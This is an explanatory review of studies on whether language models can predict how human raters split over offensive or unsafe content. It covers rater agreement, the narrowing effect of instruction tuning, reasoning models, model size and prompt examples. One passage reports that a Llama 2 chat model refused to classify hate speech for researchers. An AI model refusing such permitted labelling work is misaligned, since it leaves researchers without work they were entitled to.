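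GPT-4 also differed from the raters in consistent ways. It rated as safe 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of them, a user asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot gave an innocuous reply. It rated as unsafe another 21 that most raters called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot made a biased remark, such as a positive stereotype, or responded neutrally to a hateful one. Repeated sampling would not correct these differences, because GPT-4 was applying a different standard from the raters' on advice and stereotypes. A prompt that described the raters' standard more fully might help. The DICES researchers did not publish the raters' full instructions, so part of the difference may come from what the raters were told.

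### Which raters a model resembles

Movva and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 matches some parts of the crowd better than others. They calculated its correlation with the average rating of each of ten groups, defined by race and gender. None of these correlations differed from the overall correlation by more than chance could explain. But the groups were small, so the test could have missed sizeable differences. For Latinx women, any correlation from 0.44 to 0.64 would have been consistent with chance. Individuals' agreement with GPT-4 also varied about as much within a group as across the whole panel.

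The researchers then asked GPT-4 directly about disagreement between groups. They described how the raters had worked, showed it a conversation, and asked which of two groups had found the reply more unsafe. They compared White raters with Black, Asian and Latinx raters in turn. GPT-4's answers barely correlated with the real differences.

Predicting how groups differ is harder than predicting the average, and a model that fails at it could still predict the overall vote share well. With about two dozen people in each group, chance alone moves the gap between two groups' vote shares by about 14 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, so even a perfect predictor of the underlying differences would have correlated only modestly with the recorded ones. The result gives no reason to think that GPT-4 can predict which group will object to a reply, but it is only weak evidence that it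 can't.

Lai and colleagues report a clearer pattern in which people the models resemble. They built a profile of how each model's ghost predictions differed from the raters' grades, then looked for the people in the cross-cultural data whose own grades had the most similar profile. With profiles built from the other three datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa resembled the models least, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania resembled them most. The order was the same for nearly every model, which the researchers attribute to the models' shared training text.

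The differences between groups are small enough to be chance. If group made no difference, 25% of each group would be among the quarter of raters most similar to a model. About 22% of the 169 young men from Sub-Saharan Africa and 29% of the 133 women from Oceania were. Each figure is about one standard error from 25%, and gaps of that size are expected when ten groups are compared. The agreement between models adds little evidence, because every comparison used the same people and grades. The researchers showed that the similarity scores as a whole were not random, but this does not establish a difference between particular groups.

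### When the model states the split

In the yes-or-no tests, a model can't express doubt about a single post. In *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, Pavlovic and Poesio instead asked GPT-3.5 to divide its probability between the two labels. They used the test posts from the four datasets in the 2023 Learning with Disagreements competition, including MD-Agreement. Their prompt described the model as an expert "who considers multiple worldviews and cultural nuances".

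GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake from the models that answered yes or no, because its answers were more divided on average than the raters' votes. It kept returning 20/80 or 80/20 and rarely put everything on one label. On a unanimous post, either answer is off by at least 20 points. On a three-to-two post, it is off by 20 points if it favors the majority label and by 40 if it doesn't. A model that gives the same two answers for most posts cannot show which posts are divisive, even if its average level of disagreement looks plausible.

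GPT-3.5's stated probabilities leaned heavily towards harm. When the researchers reduced them to a single label, 97% of its errors on MD-Agreement were false alarms, as were all of its errors on the tweets about Brexit. When prompted in Arabic, it labelled every one of the Arabic posts about sexism as sexist. The results of the later yes-or-no test by Lu and colleagues imply that about 92% of GPT-3.5's errors on MD-Agreement were false alarms, compared with 59% for the newer GPT-4o.

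GPT-3.5's cross-entropy on MD-Agreement was 3.83, far worse than the 0.69 of a constant 50/50 answer and the 0.47 of the best trained system in the competition. A 20/80 answer scores at most 1.61, even when every rater chooses the label that got 20%. So a minority of answers must have raised the average by giving almost no probability to a label some raters chose.

Tests of models from 2026 show that stated probabilities now differ greatly between different companies' models. In Wang and Li's hate speech test, three models split their probability among "yes", "no" and "unclear", with extra reasoning turned off. The next table shows how often each model put at least 95% on one answer across 2,974 comments, and its divergence from the human votes on the comments that had two or more raters.

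| Model | Comments with at least 95% on one answer | Divergence from the votes, full probabilities | Divergence from the votes, top answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 0.280 | 0.332 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 0.178 | 0.232 |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave one answer a probability of at least 90% for 94% of the comments, and at least 99% for more than half. Piot and colleagues used a different selection of 9,133 comments from the same dataset. The three raters disagreed on about 30% of these, even after the researchers had removed every comment with an "unclear" vote. The model's near-certainty is hard to reconcile with that much disagreement.

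Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 5 spread its probability most widely across the answers and came closest to the human votes. The wider spread explains only part of its lead, because its top answer alone was closer to the votes than GPT-5.6 Luna's full probabilities were (a distance of 0.232 against 0.268). Most of the difference between these two models therefore came from which answer they favored. Qwen3-32B also spread its probability much more widely than Luna did, but its full probabilities were slightly further from the votes than Luna's.

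Wang and Li also tested whether people agreed more on comments that a model was more certain about, meaning that its probabilities were more concentrated. For all three models, agreement was highest on the comments they were most certain about, but the pattern was inconsistent at intermediate levels of certainty. The same models did better on news sentences that five people had classified as factual, mixed or opinion, where agreement rose with certainty for Luna and Sonnet 5, though less clearly for Qwen. The test was harder on the hate speech comments because they had only 2.4 votes each on average.

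Results on other kinds of text are similarly mixed. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues, 2026) studies whether variation in models' labels reflects genuine disagreement between people about whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and Li summarize the finding this way: the variation partly aligns with human disagreement, and models differ. The result may not apply to hate speech, because judgments about hate speech involve more personal offence than judgments about inference. In both cases, though, one model's success is weak evidence that another will match people equally well.

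## What instruction tuning does to the spread

Most of the models in these tests were instruction-tuned, and many gave answers far more one-sided than the raters' votes. Tuning may be the cause, because a base model learns from the writing of people who disagree, and tuning then rewards the answers that people prefer. Researchers have tested this explanation by comparing base models with their tuned versions, mostly on surveys and psychology experiments.

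### Why tuning could narrow a model's answers

The usual explanation relies on *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far one distribution is from another. The result depends on which distribution comes first. If p is the crowd's share for "offensive" and q is the model's, then

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This equals the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value. Swapping p and q gives KL(q‖p). For the car-park post, where the crowd splits 60/40, the two directions give these values:

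| Model's output (offensive / not offensive) | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 99 / 1 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 100 / 0 | infinite | 0.51 |

KL(p‖q) weights each label by how often people choose it, so the penalty is infinite if a model gives no probability to a label that people use. Developers train base models to minimize this divergence. KL(q‖p) weights each label by how often the model outputs it, so a model that never answers "not offensive" has a penalty of only 0.51 even when 40% of people choose that label.

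A common tuning method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses the second direction. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate model to score answers as those people would. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result is

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(score / β),

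where β sets the strength of the penalty. RLHF in effect minimizes the KL divergence from the model to this target, with the model's distribution first. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of spread to this direction, because it lets a model concentrate on one high-scoring answer and ignore other reasonable ones.

The direction cannot be the whole explanation, because both columns of the table reach zero at 60/40. A model that can output any split would therefore match the crowd under either direction. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which minimizing the second direction preserved spread. A single bell curve fitted to a mixture of two came out wide enough to cover both.

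With only two labels, the narrowing has to come from the training target. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF's ideal result raises the population's preferences to the power 1/β, which can be 10 or even 100. If 60% of people prefer the answer "offensive" for the car-park post and the base model is evenly split, a β of 0.1 turns odds of 1.5 to 1 into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the tuned model answers "offensive" 98% of the time. Sampling from a 60/40 distribution at a temperature of 0.1 would have the same effect. A larger β would preserve more of the split, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it would also keep the model close to the base model, which is worse at giving the answers people want.

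*Supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model on example answers, can also narrow the spread, even though it minimizes the same direction of KL divergence as base training. When the training data contain only one answer per prompt, a model that fits the data perfectly gives that answer a probability of 100%. It would reproduce the split among people if the data instead contained many people's answers to the same question.

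In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately narrowed the spread of models' answers. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers on opposite sides of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favor one side. After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, three models chose that side on nearly all new questions. The preference carried over to topics left out of training.

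The models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to, and often could no longer identify which answer expressed that side. A model that cannot identify dissenters' answers is unlikely to predict their share of the vote. In one test, a small amount of training on identifying both sides' answers raised a Llama model's success at identifying them and at following instructions from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. The experiment shows that one-sided training can have these effects, but not how large they are in commercial models, which are trained on many goals at once.

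### The SimBench comparison

Hu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of base and tuned models in SimBench, whose 20 datasets cover opinion surveys, personality tests, economic choices, moral dilemmas and the DICES safety ratings. They tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, including 13 base models that they could match with tuned versions. They sorted the questions by *normalized entropy*, which is the entropy of the human answers divided by the maximum for that number of options. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people divide evenly among all the options.

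Tuning raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement rose, disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss above that. The correlation between human entropy and the gain from tuning was −0.942, but it is based on averages over groups of questions, so it is a poor guide to any single question. A regression on individual questions that also included the dataset and the model explained only 17% of the variation in distance from the human answers.

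For a yes-or-no label, a normalized entropy of 0.8 means that about 24% of raters dissent. With five raters, a four-to-one vote scores below 0.8 and a three-to-two vote scores above it. This percentage depends on the number of answer options, as the next table shows.

| Vote (unsafe / safe) | Normalized entropy with two options | Normalized entropy with a third option that nobody chose |
|---|---|---|
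| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 76 / 24 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The last column applies to DICES, where raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Even an even split between "yes" and "no" reaches only 0.63, and at least 6% of raters would have to answer "unsure" to raise it to 0.8. Read literally, the SimBench trend predicts that tuning helps on most DICES conversations, including many that divide raters almost evenly. On a two-option question, the same 50/50 vote would fall in the range where tuning hurts. The threshold of a quarter of raters is therefore a rough guide for two-label toxicity tasks and does not apply to tasks with an "unsure" option.

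DICES supplied 500 of the 7,167 questions in the part of SimBench that covers general populations, and each of the 500 had about 72 ratings. Hu and colleagues do not report the effect of tuning on DICES separately. Their regression shows that, for a given model and level of disagreement, predictions were 0.033 closer to the human answers on DICES than on the Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion in African countries. This compares how hard the two datasets are to predict, so it doesn't show whether tuning helped on either.

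### What the trend can and cannot show

The crossing point is close to where two very simple predictors would cross on two-label questions. One always puts 100% on the correct majority label, and the other answers 50/50 whatever the question. If a share d of raters dissents, the first predictor's error is d and the second's is 0.5 − d. The two errors are equal when d is 25%, a normalized entropy of 0.81.

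Some base models did little better than a uniform guess. On the general-population questions, Llama 3.1 70B's average distance from the human answers was 0.331, against 0.335 for a uniform guess. Base models got closer to the human answers as disagreement rose, by about 0.25 for each unit of normalized entropy, but a uniform guess also gets closer as people become more divided. The best base model, OLMo-2 32B, had a distance of 0.271, so base models' answers contain some real information. Even so, much of their advantage on divisive questions could come from flat probabilities rather than an ability to identify which questions divide people.

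Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from base models but asked tuned ones for percentages, so each pair of base and tuned models differs in method as well as training. Their scores for the OLMo-2 models, which the developers released at several stages of tuning, help separate the effects of method and training.

| Model | Base (token probabilities) | After supervised fine-tuning (percentages) | After preference tuning (percentages) | Final version (percentages) |
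|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The method changes between the base model and the first tuned version, and the score falls at that step for all three sizes. The preference-tuning stage used direct preference optimization, which optimizes the same objective as RLHF. If the explanation based on KL divergence is right, this stage should cause much of the decline. Yet it raised the 13B model's score by 30 points and the 32B model's by 8.5, and lowered only the 7B model's. These scores average over all questions, so preference tuning could still have made the models less accurate on the divisive ones. But the scores show that preference tuning can make a model's stated percentages more accurate overall.

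The effect of tuning also varies between surveys. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared OLMo-2 7B's answers at the same four stages with people's answers to three surveys. Later stages matched people better on the World Values Survey and worse on the other two. The researchers suspect that the tuning data happened to reflect the views of some surveyed populations better than others. If so, part of what looks like lost spread may be a shift towards a different group's opinions.

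Hu and colleagues tried to measure how much of tuning's effect on a model's score comes from reduced spread. They used one regression to estimate how tuning changes the entropy of the model's answers, and another for how tuning and entropy each affect its score. Tuning lowered normalized entropy by 0.11, and a full unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so the loss of spread lowered the score by 1.74 points. Tuning's other effects added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

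They attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better instruction following. But every tuned model stated percentages and no base model did, so the figure also includes any benefit from the change of method. The estimate of 1.74 points assumes that extra spread improves the score equally on every question, but it helps on divisive questions and hurts on those where people agree. The loss on divisive questions alone could therefore be much larger than 1.74 points.

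Tuning produced a net gain, raising the score of Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6 and that of Llama 3.1 70B from 1.2 to 16.6. The best models in the overall ranking were also all tuned. A team that needs one model for both clear and divisive questions would therefore do better with a large tuned model that outputs percentages than with the base version.

### Reading both kinds of model the same way

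*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) removed the difference in method by reading token probabilities from both base and tuned models. It tested one model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on seven datasets. Most of the datasets recorded people's answers to a question, and one consisted of random draws from an urn. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over the three families. Its last column shows models trained with the paper's own method, which aims to preserve spread.

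| Dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | 0.102 | 0.294 | 0.082 |
| Film reviews | 0.032 | 0.114 | 0.032 |
| Interest in books | 0.071 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Opinions in different countries | 0.097 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| Draws from an urn | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.035 |
| Opinions of UK residents | 0.143 | 0.371 | 0.141 |
| Which numbers fit a pattern | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.053 |
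| Average | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The instruction-tuned model was further from the target than its base model in 20 of the 21 comparisons, all except Llama on the urn draws. This is much stronger evidence than SimBench's that tuning distorts a model's token probabilities, because only the model differed within each comparison. But measuring token probabilities is the method that suits tuned models least, and percentages generated as text may be much closer to the target.

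In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) had base and tuned versions of Llama 3 label the emotions in tweets, choosing from 11 options. The 8-billion-parameter base model most often gave its top label a probability of about 40%, while the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's top-label probabilities clustered near 100%. Both size and tuning raised the top probability.

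By contrast, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in every model family, the tuned model did at least as well as its base version. The benchmark tests how closely models' answers match the distributions of characteristics in real populations. But all the models did poorly, and on some tasks tuning only raised the score above zero. The result is also weak evidence about toxicity labels, because matching the distribution of a characteristic in a population is a different task from predicting how people will judge a particular post.

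### Evidence from harmful content

A direct test would compare the base and tuned versions of one model with the vote shares on toxic posts. The closest results are less direct. Besides the seven datasets, Sorensen and colleagues tested whether models could predict a person's next answer from that person's earlier ones. On tasks with a limited set of answers, tuning made the predicted probabilities less accurate in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it made them less accurate in 11 of 25 comparisons, more accurate in 3, and about equally accurate in the rest. The collection includes DICES and a large set of hate speech ratings, so tuning probably makes predictions of harm judgments less accurate too. But predicting one rater's label from examples is a different task from predicting how a whole crowd splits without examples.

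Ma and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with the raters' votes in HateXplain, but their figures cover only the tuned version. The total variation distance from the vote shares was 0.41 for the model's token probabilities and 0.45 when its chosen label was given 100%. The probabilities were therefore only slightly closer to the votes than the label alone, as one would expect if tuning had pushed the chosen label's probability close to 100% in most cases.

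Tuning for safety can also stop a model from giving any answer. The chat version of Llama 2 7B refused to classify hate speech in *Crowd-Calibrator*, like the Llama model that Ni and colleagues had to replace. A milder form of this problem might affect the share of people a model predicts will choose each answer. In SimBench, even the best models often did worse than a guess that gave every answer an equal share on questions about manipulating other people, conspiracy theories and how funny a joke is. Hu and colleagues suggest that tuning discourages models from simulating views that conflict with accepted norms. If that is right, a tuned model might underestimate how many people see nothing wrong with a hateful post. However, they reported these results by dataset only for the five best models, all of them tuned, so we can't compare them with a base model to tell whether tuning was the cause.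 GPT-4.1 also did very well on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so the difficulty is not universal.

For toxicity labels, the evidence is good enough to advise against treating an instruction-tuned model's token probabilities as vote shares. A large tuned model asked for percentages will also probably beat its base version on posts where nearly everyone agrees. The evidence for using a base model on contested posts is much weaker. It comes from a trend across mostly unrelated tasks, and a lower average distance on contested posts does not show that base models can distinguish those posts from clear ones.

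### Tuning methods that preserve the spread

Spectrum Tuning, which produced the results in the table, is a simple change to supervised fine-tuning. Sorensen and colleagues give a base model a task description and then a series of examples in random order. The examples might be one person's ratings or repeated draws from the same distribution. The model learns to predict only the answers, not the descriptions or the questions. Since many different answers can follow the same description, the best prediction for the first answer is a distribution. Later examples teach the model to adjust that distribution to the answers it has already seen, for instance when a rater has called the last three posts offensive.

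The resulting models matched the target distributions better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in 1. Using the same method on questions with a single right answer gave an average divergence of 0.111, worse than the base models' 0.083, while the same amount of training on varied answers gave 0.086. This supports the idea that single-answer data contribute to the narrowing, even without RLHF. The average was 0.069 whether the standard method started from a base model or an instruction-tuned one, so the earlier tuning had not done permanent damage.

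The method makes the model much less useful for general tasks. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model scored 5.9 and the ordinary tuned version scored 53.8. The Spectrum-tuned model also scored about half as high on following instructions. A company could use such a model only for labelling and keep its ordinary model for chat. It is still uncertain how well the Spectrum-tuned model would predict the way people split on new toxic posts, because DICES and the hate speech ratings were part of its training data and none of the seven test datasets concerned harm.

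Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used a similar method to win both tasks in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition. Examples of each rater's earlier answers were crucial to the system's performance. Broad training on other datasets helped on only one of the four competition datasets, so the system won more because it had information about individual raters than because training had corrected the model's spread in general.

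The Centaur models learned from records of people's choices in psychology experiments. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from Centaur 70B and its Llama base model. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench and the base model 1.2. Centaur did better on questions where people were more divided, while the ordinary tuned version did best where people broadly agreed. The ordinary version scored higher overall, at 16.6, but that score came from percentages it stated rather than from token probabilities.

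Averaging the weights of a base model and its tuned version takes less compute. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models, varying the proportions. Mixtures with a larger share of the tuned model followed instructions better but were less well calibrated. Some mixtures still combined ability and calibration better than averaging the two models' scores would predict, and the benefits were greater for larger models. The calibration tests used questions with correct answers, so a well-calibrated mixture could still be far from the raters' split on a contested post.

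Dierking and colleagues propose setting the desired split in advance. Their method adds a penalty to RLHF when the model's mix of viewpoints departs from a chosen target. In theory, the resulting odds between two answers are a weighted compromise:

new odds = (RLHF odds)^(1−α) × (target odds)^α,

where α runs from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (an exact match). In the earlier car-park example, RLHF turned a 60/40 preference into 98/2. With a target of 60/40, an α of 0.5 would bring the model back to 90/10, and an α of 0.9 would bring it to 68/32.

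In preliminary tests on cultural values, the method moved a model's answers closer to the target while still raising its reward on a different value. But the practical version measures the mix of viewpoints across all relevant prompts, because estimating it for each prompt would take too many samples. If the method were applied to toxicity, a model could meet a 60/40 target by labeling 60% of posts offensive and 40% harmless, with complete certainty about each one. That may be enough for a chatbot that should express a range of views across conversations, but it would not help the model predict how raters divide over a single post.

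## What reasoning, model size and prompt examples change

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This might help a model predict a divided vote by letting it consider how different readers would take a post, but it might also commit the model to one conclusion. In their main experiment, Ni and colleagues compare models with and without such reasoning, and also test larger models and prompts that include examples.

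### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers train most reasoning models using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer. If the answer is correct, the model receives a reward, and training makes similar reasoning more likely. The reward is usually all or nothing, whereas RLHF can give an answer a middling score.

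An all-or-nothing reward favors committing to one answer. Suppose developers used majority labels as the correct answers, and "offensive" was correct for 60% of posts like the one about the car park. A model that cannot tell these posts apart and answers "offensive" with probability q would earn, on average,

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The expected reward is highest when q, the probability of answering "offensive", is 1. Always answering "offensive" gives an expected reward of 0.6, while answering "offensive" 60% of the time gives only 0.52. In practice, developers apply RLVR mainly to mathematics and code. It does not reward accurate estimates of how a group would vote, so any effect on predicted vote shares would be a side effect.

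Ni and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, an ordinary instruction-tuned model answered directly. In the second, they prompted the same model to write out its reasoning first (*chain-of-thought* prompting). The third used a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 series, built on the same base. They tested five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with and without examples in the prompt, on the five labelling tasks described earlier, which gave 50 matched comparisons between the settings. Each task had 1,000 randomly chosen items and 200 contested ones. Every prompt included the raters' original guidelines and an instruction to consider why raters might disagree. The results below use stated percentages, which had matched the votes better than sampled answers.

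### What reasoning did to predictions about hate speech

The table gives the results for posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, averaged over the five sizes. Higher is better for variance correlation and F1, and lower is better for distance. (One summary table in the paper swaps some contested hate speech figures with those for chatbot helpfulness, so the figures here follow its model-by-model results.)

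| Setting | Variance correlation, random posts | Distance, random posts | F1, random posts | Distance, contested posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.362 | 0.229 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.363 | 0.203 | 0.373 | 0.202 |
| Reasoning model | 0.374 | 0.177 | 0.394 | 0.240 |
| Direct answer, with examples | 0.355 | 0.205 | 0.372 | 0.236 |
| Step-by-step prompt, with examples | 0.380 | 0.182 | 0.405 | 0.211 |
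| Reasoning model, with examples | 0.416 | 0.159 | 0.393 | 0.232 |

The reasoning models were closest to the votes on random posts, but on contested posts they did worse than ordinary models with a step-by-step prompt. Across all five tasks, the reasoning models won only 18% of the comparisons on contested items. Ni and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) significantly harms predictions where people strongly disagree.

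The model-by-model results reproduce the 18% figure only if a win means beating the ordinary model both with and without step-by-step prompting. By that definition, a reasoning model would win about a third of the time by chance, not half. Nine wins out of 50 is still well below a third, mostly because the reasoning models beat step-by-step answers only about a fifth of the time. They beat direct answers about half the time. On contested hate speech with no examples in the prompt, they beat direct answers at four of the five model sizes but lost to step-by-step answers at four.

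The losses are also concentrated in the smaller models. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly only to the largest model, R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It made the four smaller ones by fine-tuning existing models on text that R1 had written. R1 won 5 of its 10 comparisons on contested items, some by as little as 0.001. The four smaller models together won 4 of 40. Much of the harm that Ni and colleagues attribute to RLVR may therefore come from training small models to imitate a large model's reasoning.

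On random items, the reasoning models had the smallest distance in 62% of comparisons and the highest variance correlation in 40%. Both figures are above a third, so there is no sign that these models are worse at ranking items by how much people disagree about them. An editor choosing posts for a second look would lose little by using a reasoning model.

Step-by-step prompting helped the ordinary models fairly consistently. It beat direct answers in 72% of comparisons for distance on random items, 70% for distance on contested items and 64% for variance correlation, compared with 50% expected by chance. On contested hate speech, with no examples in the prompt, it reduced the distance at all five model sizes. But the average variance correlation for hate speech barely changed, from 0.362 to 0.363. The direct answers may have overstated how many raters would see hate, and writing out the reasoning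 may have lowered those estimates. That would bring a model closer to the votes on both clear and contested posts without helping it tell which posts were contested. The rise in F1 from 0.294 to 0.373 also fits this explanation.

Ni and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning models had stopped too early. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with "Wait", a trick that improves results in mathematics. The test covered the four smaller models and 40 comparisons. On contested items, one forced extension beat the natural ending 60% of the time, and two extensions beat it 57.5% of the time. The only statistically significant gain was in distance on random items after one extension, with a win rate of 65%. Longer reasoning seems not to have worsened results, but it improved them little.

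### A constant guess on the contested posts

On contested hate speech, the smallest average distance from the votes was 0.180, from Llama 3.3 70B with a step-by-step prompt and no examples. A rule that always answers 50/50 is never off by more than 0.167 on a contested item. Every combination of size, reasoning and examples therefore had a larger average error than the 50/50 rule could have on any single post.

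The constant rule's real error was probably much smaller than 0.167. Every item had at least four raters and at least two dissenters, which leaves only a few possible votes in small panels:

| Raters | Possible votes on a contested item | How far 50/50 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2–2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3–3 or 4–2 | 0 or 0.167 |
| 7 | 4–3 | 0.07 |

The example posts in the hate speech prompt have vote shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the possible shares for a panel of four raters. If panels of four were common, many of the contested posts were exact ties, and the constant rule would predict those perfectly.

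The models did not predict near-even splits on these posts, even though the prompt told them to look for disagreement. But the comparison favors the constant rule in one way, because the researchers used the votes to pick contested posts and the models weren't told which posts were contested. When all raters agree on a post, the constant rule misses by 0.5. It also has no variance correlation, whereas the models' average of about 0.36 on random hate speech posts reflects some information about which posts divide people.

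The check also changes what the 18% means. On a tied vote, answers of 30% and 70% both miss by 0.2, so distance measures only how far a model's answer is from the middle. A model can therefore do well on contested items by answering near the middle, even if it cannot tell which items are contested. ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on the votes, is an extreme case. On the chatbot helpfulness task, its variance correlation was 0.003, so it could not identify divisive items, yet its distance on contested items was 0.094, far better than the best prompted model's 0.170. The reasoning models' losses on contested posts therefore show that their answers were more one-sided there, which is a real fault in an estimate of how many people object, but not that they had less information about where people disagree.

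### What the models wrote in their reasoning

To look for causes, Ni and colleagues read the output of DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3 on 40 Gab posts on which the two models' predictions were furthest apart. Half of the posts were contested and half had little or no disagreement. R1 followed the annotation guidelines closely. If a post contained no slur, profanity or openly offensive wording, R1 typically predicted that every rater would answer "not hate speech". V3's output more often went beyond the guidelines and discussed how people from different backgrounds might react.

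One post gloated about "the left" panicking over a retirement from the US Supreme Court. R1 did not treat "the left" as a protected group, while V3 wrote that people who identify with the left might find such language offensive. V3's prediction was more divided than R1's in 35 of the 40 cases. Ni and colleagues use this difference to explain their results, saying that more divided predictions help on contested posts and more one-sided ones help on random posts, where raters agree more often.

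R1's approach would suit a platform that enforces a single standard, but it is a poor way to predict the raters' votes.

In some transcripts, the reasoning model came closer to the raters than the ordinary model did. The ordinary model tended to predict more votes for hate speech when a post used capital letters or exclamation marks. For "DEFEND EUROPA", which no rater called hate speech, the ordinary model with a step-by-step prompt predicted 60% and the reasoning model 30%. For a post that mocked Muslims without vulgar language, which 75% of raters called hate speech, the reasoning model predicted 70% and the ordinary model 30%. But on political posts, the reasoning models often predicted high shares of hate votes for conservative views that raters agreed were not hateful.

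Forty posts chosen for extreme differences cannot show how often these patterns occur, and the text a model writes may not reveal what determined its answer. But a separate result supports the idea that reasoning models are better suited to questions with one answer. When Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely majority label and sampled the replies, the reasoning models had the higher F1 in 62.5% of comparisons. The share was 36% when they asked for percentages and converted them into labels.

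### Larger models

Larger models improved more consistently at predicting majority labels than at predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues correlated the logarithm of model size with each score in 30 combinations of task, reasoning setting and prompt. Larger models did better on F1 in 86.7% of the combinations, on variance correlation in 73.3%, and on distance for contested items in only 56.7%. For negative emotions, larger models were significantly worse at predicting disagreement.

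On hate speech, the differences between models do not follow size closely. The table shows direct answers without examples.

| Model | Variance correlation, random posts | Distance, random posts | F1, random posts | Distance, contested posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3.1, 8B | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.225 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.442 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.293 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.461 | 0.158 | 0.376 | 0.240 |
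| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.337 | 0.238 | 0.274 | 0.262 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | 0.288 | 0.254 | 0.302 | 0.248 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat DeepSeek-V3, which is about 20 times larger, on all four measures. Because the five sizes come from four model families, a correlation with size also reflects differences in how each developer trained its models.

Lu and colleagues compared a small and a large version of three open model families in the yes-or-no test on MD-Agreement. Moving from Llama 3 8B to 70B raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on unanimous tweets and 2.8 points on three-to-two tweets. Chance limits accuracy on close votes, so the squared error between the model's predicted split and the annotators' actual split is more informative. On three-to-two tweets, this error fell from 0.225 to 0.207 for Llama and from 0.239 to 0.236 for Qwen2.5, but did not improve for Mixtral.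 Always answering 50/50 would have given an error of 0.01 on these tweets.

Hu and colleagues found a steadier benefit from size in SimBench, where scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated more strongly with scores on a test of broad knowledge (0.94) than with scores on a test of competition mathematics (0.48). Eight models is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that knowing more about people and the world helps more than skill at the kind of problem RLVR trains on.

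### Examples in the prompt

Ni and colleagues included five example posts in the prompt, each with the share of raters who had chosen the label, to illustrate split votes. For each task, they made 15 comparisons between prompts with and without these examples. The table shows how often the examples improved the result.

| Task | Variance correlation, random items | Distance, random items | F1, random items | Distance, contested items |
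|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 80% | 80% | 67% | 53% |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 27% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Positive emotion | 53% | 60% | 33% | 67% |
| Negative emotion | 53% | 53% | 27% | 53% |
| Ambiguous emotion | 13% | 13% | 20% | 13% |

The prompt examples clearly helped with random items only on the hate speech task. On contested hate speech they made no consistent difference, helping in 8 of 15 cases. On chatbot helpfulness, they moved the predictions further from the votes every time. Ni and colleagues have no explanation for the differences between tasks.

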